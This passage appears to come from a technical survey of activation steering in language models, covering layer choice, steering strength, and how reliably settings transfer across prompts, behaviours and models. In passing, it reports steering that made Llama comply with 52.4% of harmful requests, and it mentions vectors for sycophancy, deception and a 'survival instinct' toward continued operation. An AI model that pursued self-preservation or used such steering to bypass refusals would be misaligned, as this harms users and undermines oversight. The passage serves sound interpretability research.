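Louapre chose layer 15 for its Eiffel Tower latent, but the difference-of-means method can produce a vector for every layer. The choice of layer determines both which coefficients are suitable and how much of the model processes the vector. A vector added near the input passes through most of the model before it affects the output, while one added after the last layer passes only through the final normalisation and the output matrix.

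### Early, middle and late injection

In the usual account, early layers mostly process the input tokens, for example by joining pieces of words and relating words to their neighbours. Middle layers hold more abstract information, such as whether a review is favourable, and late layers turn that information into a prediction of the next token. The boundaries are gradual. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used linear probes to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC was already 0.915 at layer 4 and peaked at 0.980 at layer 14.

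Suppose a user adds a vector at the output of one layer in a 32-layer model, with the layers numbered from 0.

| Vector added after layer | Layers still to run | Attention and feed-forward parts still to run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 54 |
| 14 | 17 | 34 |
| 28 | 3 | 6 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 |

The added vector affects the output both directly and indirectly. It stays in the residual stream until the end because the stream is a running sum. It also changes the updates that later parts of the model compute from the stream. These changes can strengthen the behaviour, produce something unrelated, or cancel part of the vector's direct effect.

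When the vector is added after layer 4, the indirect route matters most. All 54 remaining parts can respond to the vector, and the original copy becomes small relative to the stream as the stream gets longer. Many of those parts are still processing the meaning of the prompt, so a strong push can disrupt that processing. The vector may also be poor, because the difference between the two sets of examples at this depth can reflect their particular words more than the target behaviour. That may be why early steering often favoured unrelated tokens in the tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

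After layer 14, the activations represent many abstract concepts well, and the remaining 17 layers can determine how to express them. A politeness vector added there can lead to "please" in a request and a softer verb in a complaint, because the later layers combine it with the context. A vector added after layer 28 mostly raises the scores of the same tokens in every context, because little computation remains to adapt it. A vector added after layer 31 has only this effect, apart from the effect of the final normalisation.

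Depth also limits how a vector can affect other tokens. A change to one token's activation reaches later tokens only through attention in later layers. Steering the prompt after the last layer can therefore affect the output only through the final prompt token. During generation, a vector added there can influence later text only by changing which tokens the model writes.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering at an earlier layer may also leave the later layers more opportunity to correct the change. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, although their SAE came from layer 50. In Gemma-2-27B, they observed more resistance to steering at layer 22 than at layer 34. These observations fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers compared very few layers and chose among them partly by how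 clearly the resistance appeared.

### One trained vector at each layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared layers using vectors that they trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In each run, they added a vector, initially zero, at one layer and trained it with reinforcement learning while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training sets the vector's length as well as its direction, so a poorly chosen coefficient cannot make a layer do badly.

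The table gives mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| What the researchers trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| A vector at layer 0 | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| A vector at a strong middle layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All the model's weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Most layers worked, including the first. Some of the improvement came from making the output less random, since the untrained models scored 24.8 and 21.5 when they always picked the most probable token. The exceptions were layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model, which scored about 21. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. So a local quirk can make a layer a bad place to steer even when nearby layers work well.

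The vectors reached similar accuracy but worked in different ways. Sinii and colleagues tracked the change that each vector caused as it passed through the model. One layer later, the change still pointed in a similar direction on different tokens, with an average cosine of at least 0.8. Its direction then drifted and soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for later layers, so an early vector doesn't simply turn into the corresponding later one.

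The last-layer vector in Qwen was the easiest to explain because it mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. No later layers process the last-layer vector, so it could do little more than make certain tokens more likely.

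A steering vector in the second-to-last layer worked differently from one in the final layer. Bypassing the attention part of the final layer left the vector with over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. It acted mostly through the feed-forward part and directly on the token scores. In Qwen it made words about procedure more likely, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution", which may make the model less likely to finish too early. The effects of middle-layer vectors, which often gave the largest improvements, were harder to trace to any single part of the model.

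These results come from one kind of task, and training can fit a vector to the layer where it is applied. A difference-of-means vector is not optimized in this way. When a layer sweep uses difference-of-means vectors, a sharp peak may therefore partly show where averaging examples gives a good vector, and other layers might work with a better one.

### What layer sweeps have found

Panickssery and colleagues, who used layer 13 of Llama 2 in their sycophancy example, made the sweep over all layers a standard step. In November 2026, Raj repeated this kind of search for seven behaviours in four models:

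| Model | Layers chosen | Fractional depth | Most frequent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.35–0.42 | 13, for five behaviours |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.39–0.52 | 13, for four behaviours |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 0.42–0.48 | 13, for six behaviours |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 0.63–0.70 | 18, for five behaviours |

The Llama 2 results agree well with the earlier work, although Raj found that steering worked best at layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 11 for survival instinct, the model's tendency to prefer its own continued operation.

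The common rule of steering in the middle layers is a good starting point for a search in the three 32-layer models, but it would be misleading for Qwen. A user who applied the fractional depth of 0.42, which was best for most behaviours in Llama 2, would steer Qwen at layer 11, six to eight layers before the ones Raj chose. The four models are close in size, so size is unlikely to explain the gap. They differ in architecture and training, but the study can't separate the effects of the two.

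Other sweeps also suggest that the layer should not be fixed in advance. According to *TopoSteer* (2026), steering an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had almost no effect at early layers, improved performance at layer 15, and made performance worse than no steering at some other layers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the layers where steering was effective varied strongly with the concept. If a benchmark tests every concept at the same layer, some concepts will therefore look impossible to steer when they only need a different layer.

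Middle layers may matter because the model has built most of its representation of a behaviour by then but still has layers left in which to use it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) examined how asking for a behaviour in the prompt shifts the activations, and how much each layer adds to the shift. The accumulated shift began to level off at around the layer that earlier researchers had selected for steering. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the selected layer was either the last to add a large amount to the shift or the one immediately after it. If this explanation is right, the best depth for steering could easily vary between models.

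### Reading a behaviour and changing it

A probe can detect a behaviour well at a layer where the information no longer influences what the model does next, so the layer with the best probe accuracy may be a poor place to steer. Probing takes much less computation than a steering sweep across layers, since the researcher only has to record activations and fit a classifier.

At each layer, Sadeghi and Becker compared how well a probe could detect truthfulness or sentiment with the effect of steering with a difference-of-means vector. For Llama, the added vector was always a tenth as long as the activation, which kept the relative strength constant across layers.

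| Layer of 32 | Truthfulness: probe AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: probe AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The truthfulness effect is the change in the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false one. The sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of positive words relative to negative words. The two columns have different scales, so values are comparable only within a column.

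Between layers 10 and 28 of Llama, the truthfulness probe barely got worse, while the steering effect almost disappeared. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-3-12B, where the effect fell from 0.561 at layer 21 of 48 to 0.033 at layer 42. In Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 0.600 at layer 14 of 32 to 0.136 at layer 28. The probes and steering vectors used different directions, but that doesn't explain the decline, because the effect at layer 28 of Llama was still tiny after a better steering direction roughly doubled it.

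Sentiment steering remained strong in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma it was strongest halfway through. The difference between sentiment and truthfulness may come from how they were tested. The sentiment test had the model continue "Overall, the experience was" and compared the probabilities of words such as "great" and "terrible". A late vector can raise the probabilities of those words directly. The words of a truthful answer depend on the question, so the model needs later layers to turn a general push towards truth into a particular answer. If this is correct, the best layer depends on whether a fixed set of words can express the behaviour. A user who measures a behaviour by the first word of the output may then choose a layer that is too late for steering whole answers.

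Steering can also work best well before the behaviour is easiest to detect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

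Researchers in one study chose the steering layers by steering the model's activations on a transcript without the behaviour, then asking the model whether the behaviour was present. They looked for the layers where steering most shifted the answer from "no" to "yes". This measures whether steering changes the model's judgement of a text, not whether it changes how the model acts. On new kinds of text, steering for deception or high stakes shifted these judgements but had little effect on what the model wrote.

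Raj chose layer 16 for sycophancy in the same model, using questions in which the model had to pick an answer itself. Each study found the best layer for the change it measured, and the two built their vectors from different data, so their disagreement doesn't show that either choice was wrong.

### How one coefficient can favour the wrong layer

When a sweep over layers uses a fixed coefficient, the results also depend on how well that coefficient suits each layer. In the invented example below, the steering vector has length 4 at every layer, but the residual stream gets longer with depth, so the same coefficient has a lower relative strength at later layers. Each cell gives the share of successful answers, with the relative strength in brackets.

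| Layer | Stream length | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 (0.4) | 0.20 (0.8) | 0.00 (1.6) |
| 16 | 20 | 0.25 (0.2) | 0.80 (0.4) | 0.30 (0.8) |
| 22 | 40 | 0.05 (0.1) | 0.20 (0.2) | 0.60 (0.4) |

Layer 10 would look best in a sweep at a coefficient of 1, and layer 22 would look best at 4, but the best setting is layer 16 with a coefficient of 2. A sweep with the relative strength held at 0.4 would find this setting, but only because all three layers in the example work best at that value. In a real model, the best relative strength may differ between layers, so it is safest to try several strengths at every layer.

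Raj partly deals with this problem by searching in two stages. The first stage tests every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1. The second tests the best layer from the first stage, and the four layers on each side of it, at nine coefficients from −2 to 2. For each layer, Raj adds the largest increase in the behaviour to the largest decrease, and selects the layer with the highest total. The final choice can therefore differ from the best layer in the first stage, but only by up to four layers. A coefficient of 1 also has a different relative strength at each layer, even after Raj's rescaling.

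The layer with the largest sum of increase and decrease may also not be the best layer for either one. A layer that greatly reduces sycophancy but barely increases it could be chosen over one that increases it more. Someone who wants to steer in only one direction should compare layers in that direction alone.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a fuller search that gives every layer its own coefficient, chosen from five, but this takes 110 steered runs for each combination of model and behaviour. Even then, a score based only on the target answer can favour a layer where steering does more damage. A fairer comparison would record the behaviour and the damage at several strengths for each layer, then compare layers at the same level of damage.

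### Steering several layers at once

Some users add vectors at many layers, which avoids having to pick one. But each addition stays in the residual stream, so the pushes accumulate. Suppose a user adds vectors at *k* layers, each of length *s*, with a cosine of *c* between every pair. Ignoring the response of the layers in between, the total push has length

$$s\sqrt{k + k(k-1)c}$$

If steering adds a vector of length *s* at each of five layers, the vectors sum to a length of 5*s* if they all point the same way, about 4.6*s* if the cosine similarity between each pair is 0.8, and about 2.2*s* if they are perpendicular. For the sixteen layers that Cao and colleagues steered together, the totals are 16*s*, about 14.4*s* and 4*s*. Dividing the single-layer coefficient by the number of layers is a cautious starting point, since it keeps the total no larger than when steering one layer.

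Adding difference-of-means vectors at several layers can also produce too large a shift, because each layer's vector already includes what earlier layers contributed. Suppose the gap between positive and negative examples has lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at five successive layers, always in the same direction. Adding the full gap at every layer produces a total shift of 15, compared with a gap of 5 at the fifth layer in ordinary text. Adding only the new part at each layer, which has length 1, would reproduce the ordinary gap.

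Bajwa and Poesio added the full gap at each of five layers, and their sycophancy results show that this kind of intervention can quickly become too strong. A judge rated the answers for sycophancy and coherence from 1 to 10. At a coefficient of 0.5, coherence averaged 9.67, but sycophancy stayed near its unsteered score of about 1. At a coefficient of 1, sycophancy rose to 9.71 and coherence fell to 2.88. At 2, coherence fell to the minimum of 1.00. No setting they tested gave answers that were both sycophantic and coherent. A coefficient between 0.5 and 1 may do so, as may steering fewer layers.

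Some researchers have steered a block of layers because the effect in their sweep was spread over neighbouring layers. This is reasonable, and several small pushes might disturb each layer less than one large push. If later layers damp the first push, further additions can also restore it. However, a block may work better than one layer only because its total push is larger. Showing a benefit from spreading requires comparing the block with a single layer at the same total strength or the same level of damage.

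The clearest gain comes from training the vectors for all layers together. In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, vectors trained this way beat the strong single-layer vectors above by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.1 in Llama. Training can shorten some vectors and lengthen others, which avoids the double counting in the example above. But when the models always picked the most probable token instead of sampling, several single-layer vectors did as well as the full set.

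Without training, the user has to decide how to distribute the steering strength across layers. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies the same strength at every layer except the first and last. The researchers suspect that steering the middle layers more strongly would do less damage, because it would interfere less with how the model interprets its input tokens and produces its output tokens. They leave testing this to future work.

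## Whether settings carry over from one prompt to another

In a layer sweep, the setting is chosen by averaging over many prompts, but the user applies it to one prompt at a time. Earlier results suggest that the chosen setting may not suit every prompt. In the simplified theory, the coefficient at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, and neither of Louapre's two Eiffel Tower coefficients worked on both prompts. Several researchers have since directly measured how the effect of steering varies between prompts, mostly with two-answer questions about a model's personality and attitudes.

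### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built CAA vectors for 40 sets of questions. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21, and computed steerability separately for each test question. For every behaviour, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and in several sets it did so on almost half.

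When steering worked well on the median question, the steerability values usually formed one cluster. When it worked poorly, they more often formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. An average near zero can therefore mean that the vector has two strong, opposite effects rather than no effect.

Part of the problem comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the target answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and the favoured one differed between behaviours. For example, steering favoured B for questions about accepting a new goal and A for one set about self-awareness. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some sets and little in others. Some anti-steerable inputs may therefore result from the multiple-choice format and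 have little bearing on free text, but much of the variation has no known cause.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions and a coefficient of 1. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share in individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%. The paper also tested seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as adding instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but performed about equally well. Better training prompts therefore seem unlikely to solve the problem.

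A better predictor was how closely the activation differences from individual training pairs aligned. Steering was more reliable when they pointed in similar directions. Suppose, for example, that the difference along some direction is +3 for 60% of questions and −1 for the other 40%. The average is +1.4, so the steering vector pushes every question in the positive direction, which is wrong for the 40%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

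Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^-)}$$

The ratio divides the squared length of the difference of means by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. In artificial activations with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed steerability from the average response to each dataset, so a user can use their ratio to predict that a vector will be weak overall, but not which prompts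 it will push the wrong way.

Tan and colleagues took steering vectors from plain prompts and tested them on prompts with added text, in the system prompt or the user's message, that asked for more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the plain prompts generally still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added text. This is a problem because people usually steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

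### A different best layer for each input

Tan and colleagues used one layer per model because the best layer on average was nearly the same for many datasets. The best layer could still differ between individual questions, so Gadgil and colleagues tested whether it did on 13 of the behaviours in the same two models. For each question, they computed steerability at every layer and compared the highest value with the value at a fixed layer, chosen because it was best on average for that behaviour.

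Choosing the best layer for each question instead of using a fixed layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. For a typical behaviour, about 24 of Llama's 32 layers and 35 of Qwen's 40 were each the best for at least one training question.

These gains overstate what a user could achieve, because the highest of 32 or 40 values can never be lower than the value at the fixed layer. Suppose steering were equally good at every layer, with a true steerability of 1, and the wording of each question added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of 32 independent values would average about 1.62, an apparent gain of 62% from chance alone. Neighbouring layers give similar results in practice, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. A fair test has to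 choose the layer for each question before measuring how well steering works on that question.

Gadgil and colleagues also used the same seven coefficients at every layer. On a question that responds weakly at the fixed layer, a larger coefficient might help as much as changing the layer. On an anti-steerable question, a larger coefficient makes the error worse, so changing the layer is most valuable there.

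#### A model in which the best layer depends on the input

To prove that inputs can require different layers, Gadgil and colleagues constructed a tiny model with four possible input tokens. Each of its first two layers holds two numbers, *a* and *b*. Between layer 1 and layer 2, the model replaces any negative number with zero. With the values at layer 2, their score for the target behaviour simplifies to

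$$u = 2a + g(b) - 1$$

where *g*(*b*) falls from 0 to −3 as *b* goes from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until *b* reaches 12, and then rises by 0.75 per unit. The CAA vector works out as (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

| Token | (*a*, *b*) at layer 1 | Score without steering | Score, steered at layer 1 | Score, steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
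| 3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Tokens 1 and 3 start with a negative *b*, which the model sets to zero at layer 2. Steering at layer 1 makes *b* more negative, but it still becomes zero, so only the gain in *a* remains. Steering at layer 2 raises *b* from 0 to 4, where *g* is at its lowest. Tokens 2 and 4 start with a *b* of 16. Steering at layer 1 lowers it to 10, where *g* is also at its lowest, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 20, where *g* is positive. On all four tokens, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering.

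The example shows that this can happen, not that it is common. The example also depends on the uneven shape of *g*. If the score were a linear function of the model's token scores, layer 2 would be best for every token.

### How much of the gain a predictor recovers

Gadgil and colleagues then trained a predictor to choose the layer from the prompt alone, which avoids the inflation. A commercial text-embedding model turns the prompt into a vector, and a small neural network uses the vector to predict the best layer. They trained the network on 40% of the questions for each behaviour and tested it on another 50%. They also tested it on prompts with an added instruction for or against the behaviour, although the training prompts had no such instruction. The table gives average steerability for CAA.

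| Prompt | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| System prompt asks for the behaviour | 1.42 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| System prompt asks for the opposite | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| User asks for the behaviour | 1.14 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| User asks for the opposite | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

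On plain prompts, the predictor raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. These were roughly a third and a seventh of the gains from picking the best layer after seeing the results. The rest of those gains may be partly chance and partly real differences that the predictor missed. It had only 400 training questions per behaviour to learn from.

The improvement persisted when instructions were added, with gains of 14% to 47% in Llama and 12% to 29% in Qwen. This result is encouraging, but the test was narrow because the prompts contained the same kind of question with one extra sentence. Many inputs also remained anti-steerable when the layer was predicted. On plain prompts, the share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen. With an instruction in the user's message to do the opposite, more than a quarter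 of questions still moved the wrong way in both models.

The predictor was only moderately accurate, but it still helped because a question's second-best and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average. Gadgil and colleagues report that performance degraded at the fourth-best layer. If that means the fourth-best layer was no better than the fixed one, only about three layers would beat the fixed layer on a typical question, which makes it a reasonable choice.

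The case for choosing the layer for each input looks stronger in a larger model. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, CAA at a fixed layer moved only 52% of questions in the intended direction, little better than chance. Using predicted layers raised that share to 78% and steerability from 0.23 to 0.99. The gains were smaller on longer answers. For safe answers to harmful requests in Llama, the share of inputs that moved in the intended direction rose from 48% to 56%. These tests compared the probabilities of a given good answer and a given bad one, so they don't show how often steering would make the model write a safe answer itself.

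Gadgil and colleagues also tested a method that computes a new steering vector from each prompt. At a fixed layer, it reached a steerability of 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen, higher than CAA with layers predicted for each prompt. A poor direction for the prompt may therefore be at least as large a problem as a poor layer.

### Prompts with the same meaning but different wording

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested a smaller change than an added instruction, altering some of a question's words or spellings without changing what it asks. They steered five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about six personas. They compared four ways of making the steering vector, including difference of means, and used a coefficient of 1 for three of the four.

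Their main measure, directional robustness, is the share of questions on which steering still raises the preference for the target answer after rewording. The largest reported fall was 64 percentage points, from 74% to 10%, with one method in Qwen3-14B. Most falls were much smaller. For difference-of-means vectors, the median fall across the 30 combinations of model and persona was about 9 points.

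These figures are worst cases, because Le and Le's software searched for rewordings that lowered the steered probability of the target answer, subject to a check that the meaning stayed similar. Suppose steering fails on 1% of the acceptable rewordings of a question. A user who writes one acceptable rewording at random has a 1% chance of failure, but a search that tries 200 at random has an 87% chance of finding a failure, and a directed search needs fewer attempts. We therefore can't infer from the study how often ordinary typing errors would make steering fail. Estimating that would have required a comparison group of random rewordings.

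The search also stopped once the probability of the target answer fell below 0.3. This rule largely explains the average probabilities of around 0.25 after rewording, which Le and Le describe as a collapse.

Loss of steering explains little of the collapse. On the persona concerned with religion, Qwen3-14B gave the target answer an average probability of 0.81 without steering and 0.88 with a difference-of-means vector. After rewording, the steered probability was 0.23. Losing the entire steering effect would have lowered it only to about 0.81, so the rewording probably changed the answer the model would have given without steering. Directional robustness avoids confusing the two effects because it compares steered and unsteered answers to the same reworded question.

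Le and Le's result has a different weakness. They measured it on questions where the steered model gave the target answer a probability above 0.3, whether or not steering had helped. In many settings the share was already near 50% before rewording. A vector that only pushed the model towards "Yes" could produce this result if "Yes" was the target on half the questions, which would fit the answer biases that Tan and colleagues found. If steering works no better than this, rewording can't make it much less reliable.

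Le and Le also conclude that steering got weaker on nearly every question, but they count any loss of effect, however small, as a failure. If rewording changed the effect at random, about half of the questions would show a loss. With difference-of-means vectors, 73% to 97% of questions showed a loss in Llama-3.2-3B, which is clear evidence of weakening. In Qwen3-4B the share was 24% to 66%, and it was below half for four of the six personas.

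#### The effect on the chosen layer

In a separate test, Le and Le reworded all the training questions, computed new vectors and chose the layer again with LayerNavigator, which scores layers from their activations. They report that the chosen layer shifted by up to 17 layers, but their detailed results include shifts of 20 and 21. For difference-of-means vectors, the median shift was about 4 layers and the largest about 11.

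A shift in the chosen layer does little harm if both layers steer equally well, so Le and Le also tried every layer to find the best one. In most cases, rewording moved LayerNavigator's choice further from the best layer. For one persona in Qwen3-14B, the distance grew from 1 layer to 15. The rewording was in the training data used to choose the layer, so these results don't show that a layer chosen from clean data becomes unsuitable when a user phrases a question differently.

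Vectors built from the reworded questions did somewhat better on reworded test questions, mainly for difference of means and one other method in the larger models. On the original questions, they usually did about as well as the earlier vectors. Including varied wordings in the training examples seems a sensible precaution. However, LayerNavigator often failed to pick the best layer for the new vectors.

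### The mixture behind an average

Differences between prompts also change what an average score means. In the invented example below, steering works only at a coefficient near 4 for 30% of prompts, near 6 for 40%, and near 8 for the other 30%. Steering has no effect below a prompt's working coefficient, and the text breaks down above it.

| Coefficient | Too weak | Works | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
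| 4 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 6 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 8 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

A search for the highest average success would choose a coefficient of 6, with a success rate of 40%. The vector would look mediocre, even though it works on every prompt at some coefficient. The average also doesn't distinguish prompts on which steering is too weak from those on which it is too strong. Raising or lowering the coefficient would help one group but cause failures on some prompts that now work. A similar mixture could explain why more than half of the answers failed on at least one score at Louapre's best coefficient.

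*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports the same conflict in real prompts. About a quarter of them barely responded at standard strengths. A coefficient of 8 shifted almost all of them, but the completions often became incoherent or went off topic. Anti-steerable prompts make the conflict worse, because at the chosen layer a larger coefficient pushes them further from the target.

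## Whether settings carry over between behaviours and between models

Someone who has found a good setting for sycophancy may want to reuse it for refusal, or for sycophancy in a newer model. A new behaviour needs a steering vector with a new direction, though the old layer and coefficient may still work in the same model. In a new model, it is uncertain whether the direction, layer or coefficient will carry over.

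### Different behaviours in the same model

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) published the settings they chose by grid search for each combination of model, method and behaviour. They tried every second layer from about a quarter to four-fifths of the way through each model, with integer coefficients from −3 to 3. They discarded settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions, and of the rest kept the one that scored best on validation questions.

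The table shows their choices for CAA, with the layer followed by the coefficient in each cell. Explicit bias means agreeing with toxic statements about a group, and implicit bias means giving stereotyped answers. Intrinsic hallucination means contradicting the text in the prompt, and extrinsic hallucination means getting facts about the world wrong.

| Behaviour to reduce | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
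|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 9, +2 | 10, −2 | 8, −3 |
| Implicit bias | 7, +2 | 6, −1 | 16, +1 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 7, −3 | 6, −3 | 12, −3 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 21, +2 | 14, −3 | 16, +2 |

In Qwen, the best layer for extrinsic hallucination is three times as deep as the best layer for intrinsic hallucination, and the coefficient has the opposite sign. The vectors point from incorrect answers towards correct ones, so negative coefficients should make the model worse, but the search selected them in seven of the twelve cases.

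Chance probably explains part of this. For extrinsic hallucination in Qwen, Siu and colleagues' search selected layer 21 and a coefficient of 2, which scored 0.140 on 200 validation questions. When they repeated the search without the limit on side effects, they got layer 9 and a coefficient of −3, which scored 0.135. The two settings are far apart, but their scores differ by only one question. Removing the limit only adds candidate settings, so the best score should not have fallen. The scores must therefore have varied between runs, perhaps because another language model marked the answers.

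Vector length can't explain the spread, because Siu and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1. The length of the residual stream still matters. In Louapre's measurements on the same Llama model, it was close to the layer number, so a coefficient of 3 has a relative strength of about 0.38 at layer 8 and 0.19 at layer 16. Both are well below Louapre's best setting of 0.57. Five of the twelve choices are at the edge of the range of coefficients tested, so a wider search might have found better ones.

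The limit on side effects also affected which setting the search chose. One of the other methods, PCA, steers along the direction in which the activations of the training examples vary most. Siu and colleagues used it to make the Llama model comply with harmful requests. With the limit, the search chose layer 12 and a coefficient of 1, and the model complied with 6.6% of the validation requests. Without the limit, it chose layer 10 and a coefficient of 3, and compliance rose to 52.4%. Two users who tolerate different levels of side effects can therefore need different settings for the same behaviour.

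### One layer, many concepts

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separated the coefficient from the layer by steering each model at a single layer (20 in Gemma-2-9B, 14 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). The research group overlaps with the one that wrote *Why Steering Works*. Their benchmark, SteerEval, defines concepts at three levels of detail. The broadest covers general tendencies, such as enthusiasm, the middle covers ways of expressing them, such as celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest requires a particular word, such as "hooray".

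For each concept, they chose the coefficient that worked best on validation questions. The next table gives the lowest and highest coefficients chosen for difference-of-means vectors at the broadest level, with eight concepts in each domain.

| Domain | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 3–7 | 4–7 | 3–5 |
| Sentiment | 3–8 | 2–8 | 3–8 |
| Language features | 3–8 | 4–8 | 1–7 |
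| Reasoning patterns | 1–8 | 4–8 | 2–8 |

Personality concepts in Llama needed similar coefficients, so a user could reasonably start with a coefficient of 4 for a new one. In most other cells, the highest coefficient is at least twice the lowest. The usable range can be narrow, so a coefficient tuned on one concept could easily be too weak or too strong for another in the same domain.

A concept that needs a high coefficient in one model doesn't reliably need one in another. The coefficients chosen for deductive reasoning were fairly close, at 8 in Gemma and 6 in Llama and Qwen. But across all 32 concepts at this level, the published coefficients correlate at only 0.30 between Gemma and Llama, 0.15 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.07 between Qwen and Llama. Each choice relied on only five validation questions, so two searches on the same model might also disagree, and these correlations may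 understate the true agreement between models.

Some differences between the published coefficients don't reflect how hard a concept is to steer. In Gemma, the coefficients for RePS, a method that trains the steering vector, are all even numbers from 10 to 24, while those for every other combination of method and model are whole numbers from 1 to 8. This suggests that Xu and colleagues searched a different list of coefficients for RePS in Gemma. The strength of the intervention also depends on the length of the trained vector, so a coefficient of 16 in Gemma isn't evidence that it needs twice as much steering as a model with a coefficient of 8. Differences in vector length could also explain some of the spread in the coefficients for difference-of-means vectors.

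A low coefficient can also mean that steering failed. At the narrowest level, the coefficient chosen for difference-of-means vectors in Gemma was 1 for 25 of the 32 concepts, and steering had almost no effect on these concepts. The average combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency fell from 2.76 out of 4 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the narrowest, about the same as the unsteered model's score. When no coefficient produces the required word, the weakest one tends to be chosen because it does the least damage. Trained vectors still averaged 1.72 at the narrowest level, so the failure came partly from the difference-of-means vectors and not only from the strength.

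### Predicting which behaviours will respond

It would help to know in advance whether a behaviour will respond to steering. Agreement in direction between the training pairs is one sign of this. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the steering vector. A common measure of separation is the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

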